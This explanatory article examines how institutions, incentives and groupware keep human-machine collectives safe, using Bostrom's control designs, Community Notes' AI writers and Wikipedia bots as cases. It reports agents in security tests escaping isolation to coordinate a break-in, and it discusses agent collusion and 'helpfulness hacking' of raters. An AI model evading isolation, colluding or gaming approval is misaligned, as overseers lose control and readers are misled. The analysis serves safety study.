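# Safety of human-machine collectives through institutional design and incentives

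## What a human-machine collective is and the means of steering one

A human-machine collective is a group of people and machines whose separate judgments or actions combine into one outcome. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers write the articles while bots undo vandalism and repair links, and together they produce the page a reader sees. A spam filter is another example, because the users who press "report spam" and the software that generalises from their reports together determine what reaches everybody else's inbox. A collective can be as small as a radiologist and a program that both read a scan before the hospital issues a diagnosis.

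Some of the machines in these groups are simple scripts, and others are AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions in several steps with little human direction. In both cases, the group runs on rules that determine who may take part, what they may do, what they gain or lose by it, and who decides. Social scientists call such a set of rules an institution. Nobody can vouch for every volunteer, bot and model, so the question is how far good rules can keep the group safe anyway.

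### Safe members and safe groups

"Safe" needs a definition that applies to groups. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) distinguishes collective capability, which is what a population of AI agents can accomplish, from collective alignment, which is whether its activities stay directed toward objectives, and within constraints, that humans have defined. The paper is about groups of AI agents, but the distinction also applies to groups that include humans. For example, a fraud ring of clerks and bots may be very capable but not aligned at all.

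A collective is safe to the extent that its outcomes stay within the purposes and limits people have set for it, and that someone can notice and undo an outcome that doesn't. If its purpose is to find things out, as with a panel of fact-checkers, a confident error is also a safety failure, because other people act on the answer. This definition doesn't address whether the purposes themselves are legitimate. Törnberg points out that an experiment can test whether agents keep to their stated objectives, but cannot show that those objectives were legitimate.

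Making every member of a collective safe does not make the collective safe. One reason is correlated errors, which are mistakes that members make together, so that their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that three reviewers each let through one bad item in ten, and that the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, two or more of them miss the same bad item 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), so the panel does much better than any one reviewer. If all three run on the same model and miss the same items, the panel lets through 10%, and the second and third votes add nothing. Törnberg expects correlated errors to matter a great deal among AI agents, because agents that look distinct may share a model, its training data and its systematic faults.

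Other failures come from how members interact. People who all want a shared resource to last can still run it down if each gains by leaving the upkeep to the rest. More communication can lead a group to agree too early. Coordination can also serve the wrong ends, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during security tests found a way to communicate with one another and organised a break-in. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme human case, a totalitarian state that every citizen hates but nobody overthrows, because each citizen would be worse off revolting alone.

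A collective can also be more reliable than its members. Each reviewer in the example above is unreliable, but the panel is fairly good when their mistakes are independent. Törnberg's example is science, in which fallible individuals produce reliable knowledge because they criticise and correct each other's work.

The economist Robin Hanson went further, in a passage quoted at length in *Superintelligence 22*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that someone choosing a country to retire to would ask whether it keeps theft and violence in check, rather than study residents' answers to a survey of values. In his view, people should judge future robots the same way, and strive for a law that both sides accept more than for agreement on the "right" values. The weak point of this argument is that it assumes the law binds the stronger party. Hanson's answer is that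 robots should keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves. That would help, but in the passage he does not explain why much more capable robots would keep including people under that law.

### How the idea developed

The idea that rules can make up for untrustworthy members is much older than computers. James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, reasoned that neither citizens nor their rulers are angels, so a government must be able to control the governed and also control itself. He wanted to divide power among officeholders who would check one another.

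Two centuries later, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share resources such as pastures and fisheries. According to Törnberg, her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) demonstrated how these communities can sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions (penalties for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a suspension or a loss of rights) and settling conflicts. Ostrom later separated the operational rules of everyday conduct from the higher rules about who holds authority. This is useful for mixed groups because people can keep control of the higher rules while machines act freely under the operational ones. *From Firms to Computation* (Harre, 2025) combines Ostrom's design principles with an account of firms as computational processes to think about AI governance.

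In a separate line of work, designers of hypertext (documents with links that a reader can follow) and groupware (software through which a group works and decides together) aimed mostly to make groups of people more capable. The business magazine strategy+business names two technologists, the computer interface pioneer Douglas Engelbart and the MIT management scholar Thomas Malone, who grew interested in how the design of organizations and the design of computer systems could augment each other. But better tools for working together help a group with bad purposes just as well.

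Bostrom's book took up both concerns. Its third chapter defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The reference entry *Collective superintelligence* uses the same definition. No existing firm meets this definition. According to the explainer *Are corporations superintelligent*, companies outperform individuals only on tasks that split into many parallel, human-sized pieces, such as the parts of a smartphone.

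Collectives are also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier instalment of the reading group, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in, but no faster than any individual would, and any intelligence the company adds comes from procedures and incentives that people worked out months or years before. Safety rules, too, are of little use unless they are in place before the event. Bostrom warned that a group with very high collective intelligence might still get a few big questions entirely wrong and neglect threats to its own survival. That is close to Törnberg's distinction, twelve years earlier.

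In Chapter 12, Bostrom discusses "institution design" as a means of control. The behaviour of a composite system (a firm, a state, or an AI built out of smaller agents) depends on how its parts are organised as well as on what they want, so a designer might steer the whole by arranging the parts. Bostrom sketches two arrangements.

1. A review panel. The designer tries each cognitive upgrade on a few members first. A panel of members without the upgrade studies the effects, and the rest receive it only once the panel is satisfied that it does not corrupt.

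2. A ladder of supervisors. Each layer has half as many members as the layer below, watches it as if through one-way glass, and can pause any subordinate or return it to an earlier state. A small number of humans control the whole. For N workers the supervisors number N/2 + N/4 + N/8 and so on, which never exceeds N, so oversight at most doubles the cost of computation.

Bostrom was unsure that either would work. The panel can be no more reliable than its tests, and nobody can validate those tests in advance on minds more capable than any that exist. Artificial agents may lack the fear, pride and remorse that constrain human behaviour, and very capable ones might coordinate with little or no communication. Adding parts to a system also adds ways for it to fail, so he did not accept that checks and balances could only improve safety.

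Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) opened *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* with Madison's passage on angels and used Bostrom's word "superintelligence" much more broadly than he did. They claimed that civilization is already a superintelligence, a network of people and machines that make requests of one another. It has no overall goal, but it tends to grow in certain directions, because people enter a voluntary exchange only when they expect to benefit, and such exchanges tend, imperfectly, to leave someone better off and nobody worse off.

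They used this to argue against trying to give one supremely powerful AI the right goal. If humans have enough control over such a system to choose its goal, they also have enough to prevent its takeover and spread the technology among many parties, so that many AIs serve different ends and hold each other in check.

Peterson and colleagues cite as evidence that civilization has lived with large institutions, which they also count as superintelligences, and has survived "largely successfully". This precedent looks weaker than they suggest, because companies and states work through human-sized tasks at a human pace, which gives outsiders time to notice trouble and respond. A population of fast agents may not leave that time. They say the proposal also requires that no single party be in a position to dominate and that the underlying software be secure, but that most of the world's software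 was not secure.

### Three families of means

Checks and balances divide power so that one party can block, inspect or reverse what another does, which means one party's mistakes and abuses have to get past another. Incentives are rewards or penalties, in money or standing, that depend on what a participant does. They work by making it in participants' interest to do what the group needs. Groupware changes what participants see and how their contributions combine, so that the same members reach a better joint result.

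In groupware, a reputation system is a record of past conduct that determines how far others trust a participant, or what the participant may do. Moderation is deciding which contributions to show, hide or remove. Aggregation is any method of combining many judgments into one, such as a vote or an average. Bridging is an aggregation rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree, so that one large faction cannot decide the outcome by numbers alone.

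Törnberg's proposals for a scientific journal run by AI agents draw on all three families. As an incentive, the agents' operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. As a check, independent appeals can overturn an editor's decision. The journal's software protects the aggregation from correlated errors by recording each reviewer's assessment before that reviewer sees anyone else's. Each device can fail in foreseeable ways, and Törnberg names several: operators may write superficial reviews to collect credits, reviewers may collude, and an appeal to a judge with the same biases changes nothing. He runs an experimental journal along these lines and presents the principles as hypotheses to test on matched groups of agents.

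Reputation belongs to two families of steering methods, because the record is software and the wish to protect it is an incentive. Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that the community keeps watch over officials, who behave well because they care what it thinks of them. This works only when the temptation to cheat is not too strong and others can observe the officials' conduct well enough. Cooperation collapses below some threshold of observation. An AI agent that its operator can copy, or replace under a new name, has very little reputation to lose. Törnberg would therefore hold the identifiable people or organizations behind the agents accountable, and keep records of what each agent did.

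### Four ways of deciding, six cases

Whether one of these means suits a group depends on how the group makes decisions. Malone (2018), in *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*, uses "supermind" for any group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, and lists hierarchies, markets, communities and democracies among its forms. Malone (2019), in *Human-Computer Collaboration*, gives the decision rule for each form. The table's third and fourth columns apply his scheme to the three families of means and to six cases.

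| Type | How the group decides | Means that fit best | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | It delegates decisions to individuals | Checks on those who hold delegated power | AI developers that run large numbers of agents |
| Democracy | Members vote | Aggregation rules, including bridging | Community Notes; pooled forecasts and diagnoses |
| Market | Buyers and sellers agree in pairs | Incentives, above all sanctions | Pricing agents; proposed markets for AI agents |
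| Community | Informal consensus rests on shared norms and reputations | Reputation systems and moderation | Wikipedia |

These examples fit the types only loosely. Community Notes, the system that attaches explanatory notes to posts on the social network X, counts ratings but does not follow the simple majority. Forecasts are more often averaged than put to a vote, and they can also be pooled through a market. Malone explains that a share in a prediction market pays $1 if the forecast comes true and nothing otherwise, so its price reflects something like an average estimate of probability. Wikipedia has administrators with special powers as well as norms. Malone's slides also include a fifth type, the ecosystem, in which the most powerful get their way. A collective drifts toward this type when its rules stop working.

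All these arrangements rely at some point on people to write the rules, read the reports and settle the disputes. The simplest objection to this approach is that people have limited attention, knowledge and ability to compute, a condition called bounded rationality, so a collective that depends on their judgment can be no safer than those limits allow.

The six cases are a reasonable test of the approach because they differ in ways that should matter. Together they cover Malone's four types and all three families of means. The machines' share of the work varies widely, from bots that tidy up after human editors to markets in which agents deal mainly with each other. The evidence also varies, since Wikipedia has run in public for more than two decades while some of the markets for AI agents exist only as proposals.

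Three questions apply to each case: what does the rule do, step by step; what, if anything, did people measure (capability, alignment or only activity); and which decisions still depend on human judgment? The objection from human limits would have to apply to those decisions.

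## Community Notes, where human raters judge machine-written notes

On Community Notes, users of X write short corrections to posts, other users rate them, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select which notes everybody sees. The system started in January 2021, when X was still Twitter, and Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have since introduced versions of it. In September 2025, X began to let machines write notes as well, but only people can rate them. Wikipedia, by contrast, chose not to allow text from language models.

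Machines may propose notes, but no note is published until people who usually disagree have approved it. This safety rule works only as well as the method for counting approval, and it needs enough people to rate the notes.

### From proposal to display

Community Notes contributors can add notes to misleading posts on X, such as one that presents a ten-year-old photograph as last night's flood. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors must have been active on X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. They must also rate other people's notes for a while before writing their own. X's developer guide limits a note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source.

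At first, only other contributors see the note. They can rate it helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. While the ratings are inconclusive, the note has the status "Needs More Ratings" (NMR). If contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, it becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH) and appears under the post for everyone. If their ratings are low enough, it becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH) and stays hidden.

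*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the current system. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok language models, so the operator is describing its own product. They report that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to be shown and about five to be rejected. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with NMR status had fewer than ten ratings. These notes are undecided mostly because too few people rated them, rather than because raters disagreed.

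### How the score finds agreement across the divide

Community Notes combines the ratings with a bridging algorithm, so approval from one camp alone is not enough. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the model at its core, which predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, meaning how ready raters in general are to call a note helpful.
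- i_u is the rater intercept. It is positive for a rater who is more lenient than most, and negative for a strict one.
- f_u × f_n is the rater factor times the note factor. Each factor is a number for viewpoint. If the two have the same sign, the product is positive, and the model expects a higher rating because this rater tends to like notes with this slant.
- i_n is the note intercept, which is the note's helpfulness score.

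The algorithm's input does not include anyone's politics. It starts from a large, mostly empty table of raters and notes, and uses matrix factorization to search for the values of all these terms that best predict the ratings people gave. If one group of raters keeps liking what another group dislikes, the two groups get factors of opposite sign. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that on X the rater factor closely matches political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive on the right.

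A note's outcome depends on its intercept, i_n, because the intercept measures the approval that raters' leniency and shared slant don't explain. The model accounts for leniency with the term i_u and for shared slant with f_u × f_n. The remaining terms, μ + i_n, give the predicted rating from someone of average leniency with no lean either way.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic rule for displaying a note, based on the project's open-source code and release notes. The note's intercept must be above 0.4, and its factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5. X sets these thresholds, so the company decides how much agreement is enough, and the raters' judgments determine which notes reach that level.

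For example, suppose two notes have ten ratings each and the same average rating. Suppose also that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of +1.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
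| Note B | 8 of 8 say helpful | 0 of 2 say helpful | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | No |

For Note A, both sides average 0.8, so the slant f_n is 0 and the intercept i_n is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. For Note B, the left's average gives 1 = 0.3 + i_n − f_n, and the right's gives 0 = 0.3 + i_n + f_n. Adding the two equations gives 1 = 0.6 + 2i_n, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is −0.5. Note B averaged 0.8 only because eight of its ten raters came from the side that liked it. The intercept corrects for this imbalance. With equal numbers of raters from each side, Note B would have averaged 0.5.

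The correction only deals with slant, though. If both camps believe the same false thing, a note that repeats it will score very well.

The real calculation also pulls every note's intercept toward zero, which makes it more conservative than this example. Li and Bakker point out that this pull is the same for every note, while the evidence against it grows with the number of ratings. In a simplified formula, a note whose intercept would be i without the pull gets i × N/(N + k) with N ratings, where k is the strength of the pull. With i = 0.45 and an invented k of 5, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.41 and is shown, while an equally good note with 22 ratings scores 0.37 and stays hidden.

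### Admission and quotas for AI writers

X announced the programme for AI writers in July 2025 with the slogan "Humans still in charge". PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose Community Notes* (2025) responded that chatbots make things up. The first AI writer started on September 2. Anyone can build one, but it has to pass an admission test before raters see its notes. Miller and colleagues describe three checks on a writer's 50 most recent practice notes.

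1. At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.

2. A classifier must clear at least 98% of them of harassment and abuse.

3. A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings, predicts whether people will find that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score better than the weakest fifth of displayed notes, and at most 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

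Software does all of this checking, and it's not very strict. Of 65 accounts that began the test, 13 never submitted 50 notes and 5 failed the ClaimOpinion check. The other 47 passed, but 15 of them never went on to publish. None of the three checks tests whether a note is true, and a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note.

The real discipline comes afterwards, from a daily quota. It depends on the writer's hit rate:

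hit rate = (CRH − CRNH) / (CRH + CRNH + NMR)

This is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total number of notes, including undecided ones. The algorithm calculates it over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for covering posts that few people saw.

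| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Between these points, the quota rises linearly. Suppose raters found 15 of a writer's last 100 notes helpful and 3 not helpful, and left 82 undecided. The hit rate is (15 − 3)/100 = 12%. For hit rates from 10% to 15%, the quota is 50 + 3,000 × (hit rate − 0.10), so this writer can submit 50 + 60 = 110 notes a day. If raters had left the 3 unhelpful notes undecided instead, the hit rate would be 15% and the quota would be 200, or 90 more notes a day.

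A writer with fewer than 20 notes is also limited to 10 a day. No writer's quota can exceed five times its recent daily average (the writer in the example would need to have averaged 22 notes a day to use all 110). If raters rejected eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, the limit falls to two a day.

Human writers fall well short of this standard. Among human notes that got a verdict or at least ten ratings, raters found 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a difference of 1.4 points. An AI writer with that record would get the minimum daily allowance of five notes.

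Among the three families of means, the quota is an incentive whose reward is permission to write. AI writers with a good record also get longer lists of posts to work on. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, which many users have asked for notes on. The longest has about 24,000, and a single sign of doubt, such as a reply asking Grok whether the post is true, can be enough to put a post on it. The design penalizes AI writers for wasting raters' time, which seems to me to be the scarce resource, since ratings come from volunteers and drafts take almost no effort to produce.

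As a side effect, the same rule favors AI writers that stick to claims that are easy to settle. A note on a bitterly contested subject will often draw many ratings but no consensus, and each such note lowers the writer's hit rate, which makes a large quota harder to get.

The limit of 500 notes a day also applies to each account, and an operator can have several accounts. SpaceXAI's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses more than one. In June 2026 it submitted about 40,000 notes in 28 days, or about 1,430 a day, nearly three times the limit for a single account.

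### The operator's figures for June 2026

The Community Writer is by far the largest AI writer. Miller and colleagues report that from June 2 to 29, 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X displayed, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that X eventually displayed, compared with 17% for notes by the top human writers.

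The note-writing system saves ratings partly by deleting weak notes early. A program checks the incoming ratings every 60 seconds and deletes any note that looks unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings. Deleted notes still count against the system's hit rate, so deletion doesn't remove failures from the quota calculation.

Miller and colleagues describe machine writing as adding to human writing. The number of notes displayed daily rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had only AI notes, and 30% had no AI proposal. They take the 42% figure to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and didn't feel the need to write another.

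Their own numbers suggest that the AI-written notes were not entirely "additional". If the volume of displayed notes before AI writers was 100, it is now 186. If the Community Writer's June share of 52% still held in September, it accounts for 97 of these, leaving 89 for everyone else, including other AI writers. The number of displayed human notes would then have fallen by at least a tenth. This doesn't show that machines drove people away, because retention was already falling. Truong and colleagues report that the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

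### A field test from MIT

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. They worked from X's public data and did not rely on the company's own measurements. The study is still not fully independent, because they were testing their own system and had written the 2025 proposal for AI note writing with X staff.

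On average, raters in all three political groups scored the machine's notes higher than human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was about 0.10 among raters in the political centre, nearly the same among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. By these estimates, the gap between left- and right-leaning raters was wider on machine notes (about 0.11) than on human notes (about 0.03), which matters for a system that is supposed to reward agreement.

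Yet X displayed a smaller share of the machine's notes than of the human notes, 13.07% against 18.02%. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged a post, whereas people can write as soon as they see it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. A note with fewer ratings gets a lower score for the same quality, and the median machine note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note (the counts used in the shrinkage example above).

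To test this explanation, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. The machine's notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18) and passed the threshold slightly more often (2.40% against 1.89%), but the second difference was too small to rule out chance. The timing explanation is therefore plausible but not proven.

The machine was good at finding and presenting evidence. In the reasons they ticked, raters praised its sources and neutral language more often than those of human writers. It was worse at judging whether a post needed correcting. Among ratings that were at least partly critical, raters called its notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones but "not needed" more often (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the note corrected a joke or an opinion.

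### Notes that people and a model revise together

In February 2026, X added a second way to combine AI and human contributors, called "collaborative notes". Grok drafts a note on request, and contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). De, Slaughter and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions of these notes that existed by early May, on 10,600 posts, in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

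The model selects which of the contributors' suggestions to adopt. It adopted 37.7% of those that criticised a source and 31.3% of those that proposed an edit to the wording, but only 4% of objections to using AI at all and 1.2% of personal value judgments. It also rarely acted on comments about whether the post needed a note under the programme's policies, which made up about a fifth of all suggestions. This is unfortunate because needless notes were the clearest weakness of Li and Bakker's writer.

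On average, both the final version and the best version of a note scored higher than the first draft, and notes with seven or more versions gained the most. Some of this gain may be an artefact. A draft that scores badly by chance will tend to score better next time regardless of the changes made, and picking the best of several noisy scores produces some gain even if the notes don't improve. The study had no comparison group of drafts that the model revised without human advice.

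Only 1.8% of collaborative notes were published, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The main bottleneck was a lack of ratings. Collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each new version also starts without ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. However, about three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other proposed note, so a published collaborative note is often the only one on a post.

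AI notes do better than human notes in these figures, while Li and Bakker found the reverse, probably because they compared notes on the same flagged posts, whereas the platform-wide human figure includes many notes on posts that hardly anyone saw. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out more generally that raw display rates reflect both the quality of notes and the supply of ratings.

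### Biased and coordinated raters

All of this assumes that the raters do their job. Truong and colleagues fed simulated ratings into X's open-source algorithm to test what happens when raters don't. They could count the algorithm's mistakes because the true quality of each note is known in a simulation.

When every rater rated every note and neither raters nor notes were polarised, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. When the researchers gave it 20,000 notes with realistically sparse ratings, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition they tried, even with honest raters. If the notes were also strongly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

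A fairly small minority of dishonest raters who marked down good notes could keep them from appearing, whether they acted separately or coordinated against notes from one side. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but the filter stops working when there are enough dishonest raters to shift those verdicts.

These error rates depend on the assumptions of the simulation. For instance, a note that should score 0.41 but scores 0.39 counts as a failure, though little is lost. But the general weakness follows from the design, since either camp can block a note that needs approval from both. Bridging protects the public from one faction's propaganda, but it also lets a determined faction keep an inconvenient correction hidden.

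There is some evidence of people trying to organise ratings on Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes more than twenty appeals on outside channels for followers to rate notes. In one case the organiser asked for bad ratings on a note that was already on display, and about a day later it had lost its helpful status.

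### What the raters' veto covers

Human raters have a real veto, since machines cannot rate notes. Only about 9% of the Community Writer's notes are shown publicly, even after its own filters remove the weaker drafts. Raters are clearly not approving them automatically, although many notes fail because they receive too few ratings, not because raters reject them.

Raters can only veto notes that reach a vote, however, and machines now make most of the earlier choices about the Community Writer's notes. On the longest list of posts in June, one model discarded 83% of about 683,000 posts as unlikely to earn a displayed note. Grok models wrote drafts for about 77,000 of the rest, and further models rejected most of these. Raters saw notes on about 9,000 posts, or 1.3% of the original list, and 946 of those posts got a displayed note. Users' requests and questions determine which posts are on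 the list, but raters cannot overrule a decision not to submit a note. Somebody has to write the missing note themselves, which is a good reason to worry about the decline in human writers.

SpaceXAI trained one of its two writing models on what raters had found helpful, and the models that select posts, filter drafts and delete failures all predict whether raters will find a note helpful. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, warned in 2025 that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to win approval without becoming more accurate. Language models can be persuasive, and a volunteer who spends half a minute on a note can't check much. The Community Writer uses a model to compare some notes with screenshots of their sources, but models from the same family may miss the same errors.

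Li and colleagues also foresaw that machines could produce more notes than people have time to rate. Their suggestions include reusing approved notes on similar posts, and having one AI argue against a note and another argue for it, so that raters can judge the arguments instead of starting from scratch. This might well help, but it would involve machines in rating, the one stage that X has so far reserved for people.

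The operator, SpaceXAI, also has a conflict of interest, because it sets the display threshold and the quotas and runs the writer that benefits most from them. It says its Community Writer follows the same rules as everyone else's writers, and it has published the code. This openness is a useful check, since outsiders could do the studies above only because the ratings and the algorithm are public.

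The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the 2026 studies of machine-written notes checked the accuracy of a sample of displayed AI notes. They measured ratings, speed and the reputation of sources. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before the AI programme existed.

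## Wikipedia and its rules for bots and language models

Most edits to the English Wikipedia go live as soon as someone saves them, and other editors check them afterwards. Community Notes, by contrast, doesn't show a note to the public until enough raters have approved it. Software has edited Wikipedia this way since 2002, when a program called Rambot turned American census data into short articles about towns. By 2013 another program, Lsjbot, had created a million very short articles across several language editions.

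Publishing first and checking later is safe only if people can easily find and undo mistakes. Undoing them is easy because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, and an editor can restore one in a couple of clicks. Finding them was also fairly easy when most bad edits looked bad. Language models made bad edits harder to spot, and in March 2026, six months after X let AI writers into Community Notes, English Wikipedia's volunteers banned nearly all model-written text from articles.

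### How a bot gets permission to edit

Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot to be harmless, useful and approved, to use its own account, and to have a responsible operator. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, handles approval in four steps.

1. The operator, a person with an account of their own, files a public request that describes the task and how many edits the bot will make.

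2. Other editors comment. They can object that nobody wants the task done, even if the program works perfectly.

3. A member of the group authorises a short trial, often of about 50 edits, which anyone can inspect.

4. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task. A substantially different task needs a new request.

Operators can't approve their own bots. Any administrator (a volunteer with extra powers, such as blocking accounts and deleting pages) can block an approved bot that malfunctions, even one who had no part in approving it. The operator has to repair the damage, and the public edit history lets others see exactly what the bot did and reverse it.

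The group can check whether a bot works, but it can't guarantee that people will accept the bot. The website reframe[tech] describes HagermanBot, which added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. It had approval and did what its author intended, but some editors resented what amounted to instructions from a program on how to sign their own comments. Its author then added a way to opt out.

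### ClueBot NG and the cost of a wrong accusation

Fighting vandalism was a more delicate job for bots than clerical work. The Verge's *This machine kills trolls* describes an early vandal who kept replacing pages with a picture of Squidward from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Four editors responded with AntiVandalBot, which followed fairly simple rules. ClueBot, which also used rules of thumb, arrived in 2007. Its successor, ClueBot NG, replaced the rules with machine learning in 2010.

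ClueBot NG learns from edits that people have labelled as vandalism or as constructive. Its operators explain the method on the bot's user page. A Bayesian classifier first compares the words in a new edit with the words typical of each group. A neural network then combines this result with other features of the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bot restores the previous version and leaves the editor a warning, with a way to report a mistake. The final checks before a revert include a filter that generally spares experienced editors. Another normally stops the bot from reverting the same person on the same page twice in a day, and this limits how often it can overrule an editor who keeps restoring a change.

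The operators set the threshold by capping the false-positive rate, which is the share of constructive edits that the bot wrongly reverts. They first set the cap at 0.25% and later tightened it to 0.1%. By their estimates, the bot catches about 55% of vandalism at the looser setting and about 40% at the tighter one. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 constructive edits and 1,000 acts of vandalism, the looser setting would wrongly revert up to 25 constructive edits and catch about 550 acts of vandalism, while the tighter one would wrongly revert up to 10 and catch about 400.

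| Cap on false positives | Vandalism reverted | Good edits wrongly reverted | Share of reversions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 550 | 25 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 400 | 10 | 2.4% |

The tighter setting spares 15 good edits but leaves 150 more acts of vandalism for others to find. This is a sensible trade as long as others are there to find them, because a patroller can undo a missed act of vandalism in seconds, while a newcomer whom a machine has wrongly called a vandal may never come back.

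In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used four outages of ClueBot NG in the first half of 2011, lasting from days to weeks, as natural experiments. The time it took to revert a bad edit almost doubled. At first, a smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted, but other reviewers eventually reached them. They included people patrolling with semi-automated tools and editors who happened to come across the damage.

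The bot mostly saved time. While it was down, readers saw vandalised pages for longer, but the damage didn't accumulate. This result comes from one bot in one half-year, and it depends on people being able to recognise the damage on sight.

A dispute followed about whether bots interfere with each other. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human reverted other humans about 3 times. Some of the exchanges lasted years. The paper described them as conflicts between programs that each worked as intended.

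Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis later that year and also looked at what the bots were doing. Many reversals happened because editors renamed a page and then changed their minds. For example, suppose page A redirects readers to page B. If editors rename B as C, a bot points A at C, and if they later restore the old name, another bot points A back at B. The database records this as one bot reverting another, though both bots worked as intended and people's decisions caused both edits. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that the overwhelming majority of the supposed fights were routine maintenance like this. Bots also make far more edits than people, which inflates any count per account. Their interpretation is the more convincing one, and it is a reason not to use the number of reversals as a measure of trouble.

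### Awards for volunteers

Wikipedia needs editors to patrol for vandalism, but automated patrolling can drive potential editors away. In 2013, Halfaker, Geiger and two co-authors argued in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that Wikipedia's defences against vandalism, including its automated tools, had contributed to its loss of editors by also rejecting well-meaning newcomers.

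In a field experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, published in 2017, the economist Jana Gallus tested whether a symbolic award would keep newcomers editing. She took about 4,000 new editors and gave a random selection an award called the "Edelweiss with Star". The award carried no money or privileges and had no value outside Wikipedia, and most winners edited under pseudonyms. In the following month, the share of editors who stayed active was about 20% higher among the winners than in the control group, and some effect persisted for a year.

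Gallus assigned the award at random, so the difference can't be due to better editors winning it. But she measured whether editors stayed, which doesn't show that the articles became more accurate.

Paying volunteers might work less well than giving them badges, because money can crowd out the motives they already have. Someone who edits to be useful, or to belong to a community, may come to see the work as a badly paid job. Richard Titmuss made this argument about blood donation in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). In a Swedish experiment that Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson published in 2008, an offer of payment cut the number of women willing to become donors by almost half, but had no significant effect on men. The effect disappeared when donors could give the money to charity.

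Later field studies of blood donation mostly found that rewards increased donations, so crowding out is a risk but not inevitable. The risk is still a reason for Wikipedia to be careful about paying for review. Paying some reviewers might increase checking, but it might also make the others wonder why they work for free.

Awards can't motivate a bot, so Wikipedia has to reach it through its operator.

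### When writing became cheaper than checking

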